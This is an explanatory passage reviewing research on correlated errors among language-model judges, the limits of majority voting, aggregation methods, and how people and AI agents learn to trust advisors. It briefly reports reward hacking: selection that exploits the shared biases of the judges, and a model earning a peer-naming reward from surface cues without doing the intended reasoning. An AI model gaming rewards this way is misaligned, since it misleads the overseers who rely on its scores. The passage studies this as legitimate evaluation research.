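false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two sources accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, their rate of false agreement is the share of false claims that both accept. This share can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, because both sources have to make the mistake. It also can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if each source accepts 60% of false claims, at least 20% of false claims must be accepted by both.

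With error rates of 10% and 5%, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 5%, ten times the rate under independence:

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of the better source's errors that the other source contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

Each source's own error rate is the same in every row. In the last row, a second opinion never catches a mistake by the better source.

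### The effective number of votes

For larger groups, survey statisticians have a formula that goes back to Leslie Kish. The *effective number of votes* is how many independent sources would carry as much information as a given correlated group. For k sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k sources have independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/k. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so the average is only as reliable as one from a smaller group of independent sources. When ρ = 1, averaging any number of sources is no more reliable than using one.

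*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine language models from seven companies, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18.

Adding more judges of the same kind would help little. The first five provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The figure describes only how much averaging reduces error. The pattern of votes might reveal more than the average does, which matters for some of the remedies below.

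### How much language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

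Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their makers and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer came close to the copies in the opening example, giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

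A plausible wrong option could lead many models to the same answer even if they had nothing else in common. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer then count as making the same error. Both effects may account for a larger share of the errors recorded for accurate models, which make fewer ordinary errors. But a tendency to choose the same wrong option harms anyone who relies on agreement, whatever its cause.

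Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers are used as the answer key for scoring others. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever the judge made the same ones. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because they were marked wrong on questions they got right and the judge got wrong.

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had to decide how two short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the truth. The study compared the panel's vote with its best member and with a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns voted independently, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets:

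| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 MNLI items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would be right in about 99.98% of unanimous verdicts.

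Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, where the models side with a minority of people, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar and reduced the panel to 1.94 votes.

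The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true answer, did not correct for the judges' shared mistakes. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, and gained less than one point on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models on a very different subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which counts pairs of models. If three models fail and two of them choose the same option, two thirds of the failing models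 chose the most common wrong answer, but only one of the three pairs agrees.

The hardest questions in this benchmark show how shared errors can come from the question itself. Some questions referred to a document that the models had not received, or to a court ruling too recent for their training data. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models chose a more concrete option. One had a misprint in an answer option, which read "thirty percent (10%)".

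### Do different model families help?

The nine-judge study found little benefit in combining models from different companies, an obvious remedy if training causes shared errors. The error correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60.

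Gorbett and colleagues examined the same remedy with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged claims from five datasets. For this comparison they used probes rather than the models' written answers. The probes were simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. False agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims within families to 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

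The formula for false agreement shows why a clear drop in correlation helps so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models will then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts 15% of false claims reduces it to 8.1%. A modest gain in accuracy therefore helps about as much as switching to a model from another family, and if that model is less accurate, the benefit of switching can disappear entirely.

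False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a far larger spread than the difference between the two kinds of pairing. A user with some verified answers would therefore do better to measure false agreement for the particular pair than to rely on company names.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped their models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is limited evidence about shared errors, because two strong models often agree when both are right.

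### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that any method that selects one of the models' answers, such as a vote, must fail on the questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a share β of all questions, the method's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The paper also proves that, for three or more models, the error correlations between pairs do not determine β.

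A small example makes this concrete. Three sources answer 1,000 questions. Each is wrong on 200 of them, and every pair is wrong together on exactly 40, as independence would predict. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero. These facts are compatible with very different patterns:

| Number of sources that are wrong | Fully independent errors | Never all wrong together | Often all wrong together |
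|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 520 | 480 |
| One | 384 | 360 | 480 |
| Two | 96 | 120 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| *Questions a majority vote gets wrong* | *104* | *120* | *40* |

Comparing the sources in pairs can't show whether all three fail together on none of the questions or on 4% of them. In this example, the vote does best in the last column, because every error that two sources share falls on the same 40 questions. But the sources agree on all 40 of those wrong answers, so no disagreement would prompt anyone to check them.

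Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from the first half of 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics questions, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all pairs predicted that they would all be wrong on 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of questions, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five.

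Question format made a large difference. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. He then removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, had five language models grade the written answers, and found 10 that every model missed. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to choose the right answer by luck, so a multiple-choice test can make a group seem to know more than it does.

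At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but that also doesn't mean some model knew the answer each time. In any case, finding β requires an answer key, at least for a sample of questions.

### Agreement when there is nothing to know

Shared knowledge and shared misinformation both make models agree. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything else does. They showed language models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though there was no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

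The measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for each model's overall preference for particular letters, so a shared preference for "A" can't explain the result. Something in the strings led different models to the same choice. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share built-in tendencies as well as knowledge. The tendency could be trivial, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, and the experiment doesn't show how much such tendencies contribute to mistakes on real questions.

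In their main experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether cleverer ways of counting votes could overcome shared errors. Five open-weight models each answered 335 yes-or-no questions 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers compared a majority vote with rules that used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how other models would vote. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer from one model.

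On 100 factual questions from BoolQ, weighting a model's repeated answers by stated confidence, rather than counting them equally, raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 80% to 84% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 77% to 74%. With so few questions, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Across the four question sets, stated confidence followed agreement among the models about as closely as it followed accuracy, so giving confident votes more weight mostly reinforced the answer that was already popular.

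The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, did no better. It can pick a correct minority answer if some voters know the truth and expect to be outvoted. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended gave the right answer 80% of the time. On the other question sets, doing the opposite performed at about chance, so nobody could have known in advance whether to follow the rule or reverse it.

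Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme test because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which makes it a collection of "wicked" cases by design. The forecasting questions were extreme in another way, because they concerned events after the models' training data ended. Every rule was right about half the time on them, since pooling votes can't supply information that none of the voters have.

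### Why scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all

Suppose three judges give an essay 8, 8 and 9 points out of 10. The essay may deserve about 8 points, or it may deserve 5 and all three judges added about three points because it is long. The scores are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, in general, scores alone can't separate an answer's quality from an error that all the judges share. They treat each score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's error. If the quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, every score would stay the same. The amount can differ from one answer to the next, so the same scores can fit different conclusions about which answer is truly best. More judges, more answers and better statistics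 don't help, because these explanations all fit the scores equally well.

Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that they don't share. Let each judge's error be the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, and let there be J judges. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

A panel whose judges disagree more can still be more accurate on average. Suppose nine judges have a shared error with a variance of 4 and individual errors with a variance of 1. Their disagreement is 0.89, and the variance of their average error is 4.11. Another nine judges have no shared error, but their individual errors have a variance of 4. Their disagreement is four times as large, at 3.56, but the variance of their average error is 0.44.

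Shared errors matter even more when somebody uses the scores to choose an answer. A program that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score tends to select answers that benefit from the judges' shared weakness. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors without very heavy tails, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that part of the limit by a factor of 1.7.

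Afrin and Shihab name two solutions, an outside check or an additional assumption. The most direct outside check is an *anchor set*, a small group of questions with verified answers. A stronger judge is a riskier anchor, because its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that two anchors can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a judge from outside the panel.

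True-or-false claims have the same limitation, because when two sources accept a claim, their votes look the same whether it is true or false. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this with pairs of contradictory claims, which give a minimum rate of false agreement without labels. They also tried to find the shared errors among accepted claims from the models' internal activations. A detector they trained on labeled examples ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it had learned from, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

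### Modeling the dependence between judges

The other way out is to assume something about how the errors are related. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighboring particles tend to line up. Here the "particles" are votes. With each vote J equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a pattern of votes, given the correct answer, is proportional to

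exp(sum of h_j J_j over all judges + sum of W_jk J_j J_k over all pairs).

h_j represents judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and W_jk the tendency of judges j and k to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the votes are conditionally independent and the model is the same as Dawid–Skene's. If W_jk is positive, the procedure can treat agreement between j and k as partly redundant. As in Dawid–Skene, the user estimates all these numbers from unlabeled votes by alternating between estimating the answers and updating the numbers.

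In the simpler version, the links between judges are the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with corrected weights. In the fuller version, the links can differ, so agreement itself becomes evidence. For example, each judge might vote yes half the time whatever the correct answer is. When the answer is yes, they nearly all vote the same way, sometimes all yes and sometimes all no, but when the answer is no, they split. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes. With enough judges, a method that takes into account how lopsided the vote is will almost always find the answer. A group counted as two effective votes can therefore provide more information than two independent votes would.

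Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with six language models as judges. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is correct.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Ising model, same links | Ising model, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
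| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are large, but the method needs more judges than Dawid–Skene does. For yes-or-no questions with four judges, the fuller version has 21 unknowns, but the votes supply only 15 independent numbers. With five judges both counts are 31, and with six there are 43 unknowns and 63 independent numbers. The model also represents dependence only between pairs of judges, and Chen's results suggest that pairs may not capture the failures of a whole group.

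*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a few hidden influences affect many judges at once. One is the answer's true quality, and the others are distractions such as length or style. The method separates these influences by analyzing how the judges' scores vary together. By default, it treats the strongest influence as quality, so if length sways the judges more than quality does, it will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small anchor set of human ratings when that default is in doubt.

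The CARE paper tests two versions of the method on 12 public datasets, with 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges. The version for numerical scores had the smallest average error on all six datasets with such scores. Its largest improvement, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote, a weak way to combine numerical scores. On the same dataset, its error was about 8% lower than that of the best competing method.

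One of the two versions scored highest on five of the six datasets with yes-or-no answers or preferences, but it was not always the same version. On SHP, a collection of human preferences between online answers, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%. Without an answer key, a user would not know which version to trust. Assuming independence could reduce accuracy just as much. On one set of preferences between chatbot replies, Dawid–Skene scored 55.1% and a majority vote 70.1%.

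*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as ordinary weighting, but it doesn't test them on its panel. Zhao and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains, which suggests that modeling dependence can recover some of what a simple vote loses. But Afrin and Shihab's proof still applies, so if the assumption about the hidden influences is wrong, the scores alone won't show it.

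### Where voting does help

Many of these comparisons set a vote against the best single model, which is a demanding standard because finding that model usually takes an answer key. On the Colombian law questions, the 15-model vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points more accurate than the average model. A user who didn't know which model was best would have done better, on average, by taking the vote than by picking a model at random. The nine judges' vote on MNLI also beat the average judge, by about four and a half points.

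Voting works best among sources of similar quality that make different mistakes. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. He then took six models of roughly equal accuracy and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best model. Votes among different models were more accurate by 2.7 points on average and stayed ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

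Collecting many answers also helps when something other than voting can pick the right one. For example, tests can check code, and a proof checker can verify a proof. Only one answer has to be correct, so each additional answer is another chance to find one that passes.

Votes can also help decide what to check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports that polling language models usually doesn't make their answers more truthful, but suggests that agreement may still be useful as a warning that a question needs extra checking. In the nine-judge study, disagreement was the better warning. Unanimous verdicts on MNLI were right 90.9% of the time, and disputed ones 63.1%. Checking all 681 disputed items would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but not the 29 or so that all nine judges made.

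## How people and AI agents learn whom to trust without feedback

A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion has usually already formed an opinion. The doctor can then judge the colleague by how often the two of them agree, without consulting a third source. This method treats the doctor's own opinions as correct, even when they are wrong.

### A real but weak signal

Suppose a learner is right on 71% of two-option questions and has an advisor who is right on 80%. If their mistakes are conditionally independent, they agree on 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 62.6% of questions. With an advisor who is right on 60%, the learner agrees on 54.2%. The 20-point difference in the advisors' accuracy therefore produces only an 8.4-point difference in how often the learner agrees with them.

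The difference shrinks by a factor of 2 × (the learner's accuracy) − 1, so weaker learners have less to go on:

| Learner's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% advisor | Agreement with the 60% advisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 71% | 62.6% | 54.2% | 8.4 points |
| 59% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | −4 points |

A learner who judges the advisors by how often they agree with her own answers can't tell them apart if she is guessing, and will prefer the worse one if she is usually wrong. Because of random variation, even a learner who is right 71% of the time has only about an 80% chance of agreeing more often with the better advisor over 60 questions with each.

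Agreement also understates how good the advisors are. Learners who know their own accuracy can correct for this. For the better advisor, the correction is (62.6 − 29) / 42, which gives 80%. But if the learner wrongly believed they were right 90% of the time, the correction would give 66% and 55% for the two advisors. People who overrate themselves will therefore underrate good advisors, although they may still rank them correctly.

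### Giving more weight to confident answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge an advisor by whether the advisor agrees with them, weighting each agreement by how sure they were of their own answer. If a learner is 95% sure and the advisor agrees, the advisor is probably right and gets a credit of 0.95. If the advisor disagrees, the credit is 0.05. When the learner is only 55% sure, the credits are 0.55 and 0.45, so whether the advisor agrees makes little difference. The learner's trust in the advisor is the average of these credits.

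Suppose the learner is 92% sure on half the questions and guesses on the other half, and that this confidence is accurate. Overall accuracy is still 71%. On the guesses, the learner agrees with each advisor half the time, whatever the advisor's accuracy. On the questions where the learner is 92% sure, the learner agrees with the 80%-accurate advisor 75.2% of the time and with the 60%-accurate advisor 58.4% of the time, a difference of 16.8 points. Simple counting mixes this information with noise from the guesses, which the confidence rule removes by scoring every guess 0.5. After 60 questions with each advisor, the confidence rule ranks the better one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for simple counting.

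The average credits, 61% and 54%, are no closer to the advisors' true accuracies than simple agreement rates are. The rule's advantage is that it ranks the advisors better, which depends on the learner's confidence being a good guide to which of their own answers are right. When the learner is 95% sure of a wrong answer, the rule gives nearly full credit to an advisor who makes the same mistake and almost none to an advisor who gives the right answer.

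### Advisors who share the learner's mistakes

In three experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which contained more, and said how sure they were. A virtual advisor then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep participants right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants learned after each question whether their final answer was wrong. The others saw only their overall score after each block of questions. Because all the advisors appeared equally often, participants couldn't use that score to tell which advisor was better.

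In the first experiment, 46 people met four advisors whose mistakes were independent of their own. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was more confident when right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants rated the accurate and the well-calibrated advisors as more competent, and these advisors' advice changed participants' confidence more. These preferences did not differ reliably between people with and without feedback.

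That is encouraging, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among those without feedback, the effects on competence ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but the effects on how much people used the advice were reliable.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Out of every ten questions with an advisor, a participant would get about seven right and three wrong, and the program controlled how often the advisor agreed in each case:

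| Advisor | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Advisor's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The second advisor in the table behaves much like an independent one, which would agree on 5.6 of the 7 and 0.6 of the 3. The third shares most of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them as more competent and did not reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but agreement still mattered, even though participants could see that it did not make an advisor more accurate.

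The participants without feedback used the accurate advisors' advice slightly more, although their ratings didn't reflect this. Simple counting can't explain the difference, because the advisors being compared had the same agreement rate. The confidence rule can explain it, because at any given agreement rate the accurate advisors agreed more often when the participant was right, and people tend to be surer when they are right.

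Participants also learned about the advisors themselves, rather than only discounting each piece of unwelcome advice. An advisor who had usually agreed with a participant had more influence even on questions where the two disagreed.

The third experiment tested confidence directly. Its three advisors had the same accuracy (70%) and the same overall agreement rate (58%), but differed in when they agreed. When the participant's answer was right, the "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was sure and 60% if unsure. The "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and the unbiased advisor agreed 70% of the time either way.

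Of the 48 people in the analysis, those without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor highest, as the confidence rule predicts, but its lead over the anti-bias advisor was not statistically reliable. They rated the unbiased advisor lowest, which the rule does not predict. Those with feedback rated the anti-bias advisor highest, perhaps because it supported them when they needed it. Across the three experiments, the confidence rule predicted people's final confidence reliably better than simple counting did, but the advantage was very small. The evidence that people use their own confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that they use agreement.

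### When everyone learns this way

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated populations of agents that judged each other by this rule. An agent's trust in another started at 0.5, and after each meeting it moved a tenth of the way towards the latest credit. When the agents' mistakes were independent, they came to trust more accurate agents more without feedback, although inaccurate agents were worse at telling good advisors from bad ones.

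The result changed when half the agents began with a tendency to answer "A" and the other half with a tendency to answer "B". The two groups were equally accurate, but without feedback, agents came to trust members of their own group more. Pescetelli and Yeung then let the agents revise their tendencies with experience. The tendencies soon disappeared when agents met at random, but persisted when agents chose advisors based on trust and rarely got feedback, because they kept consulting others who shared their tendency.

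### Which advisor people choose

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied that choice in nine experiments with 360 participants. Each participant got to know two advisors separately and then chose between them on further questions. Some did the dot task. Others answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, with or without feedback while getting to know the advisors.

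| Share of choices that went to | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more accurate advisor rather than a less accurate one | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| The more agreeing advisor rather than a less agreeing one | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| The agreeing advisor rather than the accurate one | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The 45%, 46%, 51% and 52% were not reliably different from an even split. In the first row, people without feedback preferred the accurate advisor in the dot task but not in the dates task. This is unsurprising if they judged advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them. Participants were right on about 59% of the before-or-after date questions and saw only 15 with each advisor, so the accurate advisor would have agreed more often than the other for only about half of the participants, and less often for about a third.

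In the bottom row, people chose the agreeing advisor only 17% of the time with feedback, but about half the time without it. In the dot task, advice from the agreeing advisor had lowered participants' accuracy by about one point, while advice from the accurate advisor had raised it by about five.

On average, people chose each advisor about 50% of the time, but some always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest were spread between them. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that opposite preferences may have canceled out in the average, but they can't rule out that the preferences were arbitrary.

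People who only counted agreements would have chosen the agreeing advisor far more often, because in the dot task it agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the accurate one. The confidence rule makes the gap much smaller. For a learner who was 92% sure on half the questions and guessing on the rest, the agreeing advisor would get an average credit of 63% and the accurate one 61%. The agreeing advisor loses most of its lead because it agreed just as often when the learner was guessing, and those agreements don't count under the rule. This may help explain the even split, though real people's confidence separates their right and wrong answers less clearly.

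Other results from the study give the theory less support. When Jaquiery and Yeung compared participants with each other, they found no reliable link between how often an advisor had agreed with someone and how strongly that person preferred the advisor. This was a weak test because the study was designed so that agreement rates varied little. The study also excluded 52 people from the dot task because their confidence reports were too uniform or too lopsided for the program to generate the advice. These people might have had trouble using a confidence rule.

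### AI agents that see their peers' past answers

A language model that works with other models can also use its own knowledge to judge which of them to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, the answers of several other models (the "peers"), and those peers' answers to five earlier questions.

Researchers first tested two small models with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They trained each model with a reward for correct final answers, then swapped the peers' roles on the last question only, which would mislead a model that relied on the peers' history. When the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems. The model was largely ignoring the history and judging the peers' current answers.

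When both peers were wrong on the last question, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in programming. It had learned to pick between the peers' answers but was poor at rejecting both.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. In the first, the model gets only the history and writes a short assessment of each peer. In the second, it gets these assessments, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. This keeps a persuasive new answer from influencing the assessments.

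Zhou and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and harder science questions from GPQA. In one setting, three of the four peers were always wrong and argued persuasively for their answers. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the peers' new answers and up to 97.8% when it first assessed their history.

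Swapping the peers now had a large effect. In one version, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, which shows that it relied on its assessment of the peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully. GPT-5-mini also gained much less from the history.

Relying on the peers' history lowered accuracy when every peer was wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% in this case without the history, but only 35% with it, after naming the peer it trusted most. The peer's good record led the model to accept wrong answers that it would often have rejected. When Zhou and colleagues also gave the model its own independent reasoning about the question, its score recovered to 55%. The test had only 40 questions, but the drop from 72.5% to 35% amounts to 15 of them.

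### How the models recognized the reliable peer

The histories do not show which past answers were right. The examples that Zhou and colleagues print give only each earlier question, its answer options and each peer's choice. Agreement among the peers doesn't help either. In the setting with three unreliable peers, the reliable one never agrees with the others, so any majority among the peers is wrong.

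The model therefore has to grade the past answers itself. In one example, the question is which date is the first day of spring in the United States, and the four peers choose March 21, April 1, April 21 and May 21. Because one peer is always right and the other three are always wrong, a model that can correctly answer just one of the five past questions can identify the reliable peer. People who had to tell an 80% accurate advisor from a 60% accurate one faced a much harder problem.

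This explanation fits how often the models named the right peer. On MMLU-Pro, the models that Zhou and colleagues checked named the right peer 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA, where a model is less likely to know the answers, three larger models were still right 85% to 92.5% of the time, but two small ones, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, were right only 40% to 52.5% of the time.

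Unlike the larger models, the two small models were also trained with a reward for naming the peer that really was reliable. The training and test histories drew on the same pool of questions, 100 for MMLU-Pro and 50 for GPQA, so each question came up about 40 times in training, and the models could have learned some of the answers. This probably isn't the main explanation on MMLU-Pro, because Qwen 3-4B used the histories about equally well before training. But the reward relied on labels, so these models' results are not evidence that an agent can learn whom to trust without them.

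The same caution applies to other trust scores for AI agents. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score messages by how a model distributes its attention over the words, and keep a record for each agent. The classifiers that produce the scores learn from messages already labeled as, for example, false or illogical.

In a more natural setting, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the strong peer and three weaker models as the other peers. Gemini 3 Flash itself gained little from these peers, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because the strong peer had nothing new to offer it.

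### Trust learned from reward or from similar predictions

An agent can also learn whom to trust without being told which peer is reliable, if it earns a reward whenever its final answer is right. In the long run, following an advisor who is 80% accurate earns the reward on 80% of questions, and following one who is 60% accurate earns it on 60%. The agent can use this 20-point difference to tell the advisors apart, while a learner who relies on agreement has a difference of 8.4 points.

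But the reward doesn't show which advisors deserve credit. If the agent would have answered correctly anyway, the reward contains no information about the advisors, and if all the advisors gave the same answer, it provides no way to tell them apart. Such learning can be slow. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, with only the peers' answers visible, the two-step method trained on this reward alone raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on programming problems from 75.7% to 77.0%. Adding the reward for naming the reliable peer raised it to 89.2%.

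Rewarding the final answer still requires someone to know whether it is right. The reward for naming the peer needs even closer control. When Zhou and colleagues added this reward without separating the two steps, accuracy on the same problems fell to 55.4%, because the model used cues in the new answers to earn it without studying the history.

Programs that learn together can do without rewards by comparing their predictions on unlabeled data. Each program first learns from its own examples, and then all of them classify the same new items. Each program gives its peers weights according to how similar their predictions are to its own, and uses the weighted average as the target for its next round of training. This is the same agreement rule the learner used, and it has the same weakness. If a program agrees with one peer on 80% of items and with another on 62.6%, and the weights are proportional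 to agreement, the first peer gets 56% of the weight and the second 44%. Yet if these peers behaved like the two advisors in the dot task, the first would be right only 62.6% of the time and the second 80%.

Repeating the process can make the problem worse, because programs that have each trained on a mixture of their own and their peers' predictions tend to agree more, whether or not they have become more accurate. Agreement in the second round is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement in the first.

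### Comparing trust with a hidden truth

All of these experiments on trust use a similar design. The researchers decide how reliable each advisor or peer is, hide this from the learner, and afterwards compare it with the learner's ratings, choices or named favorite. If they match, the learner had enough information, under those conditions, to favor the better source.

A match between a learner's trust and its sources' accuracy doesn't show which information the learner used. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, accuracy and agreement went together, so the results couldn't show whether people detect accuracy itself without feedback. When the second experiment separated the two, people's ratings followed agreement. Swapping the language models' peers similarly showed that some of the models scored well without using the history at all. A match is therefore most convincing when the design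 includes an inaccurate source that the learner has some reason to favor, such as one that shares the learner's mistakes.

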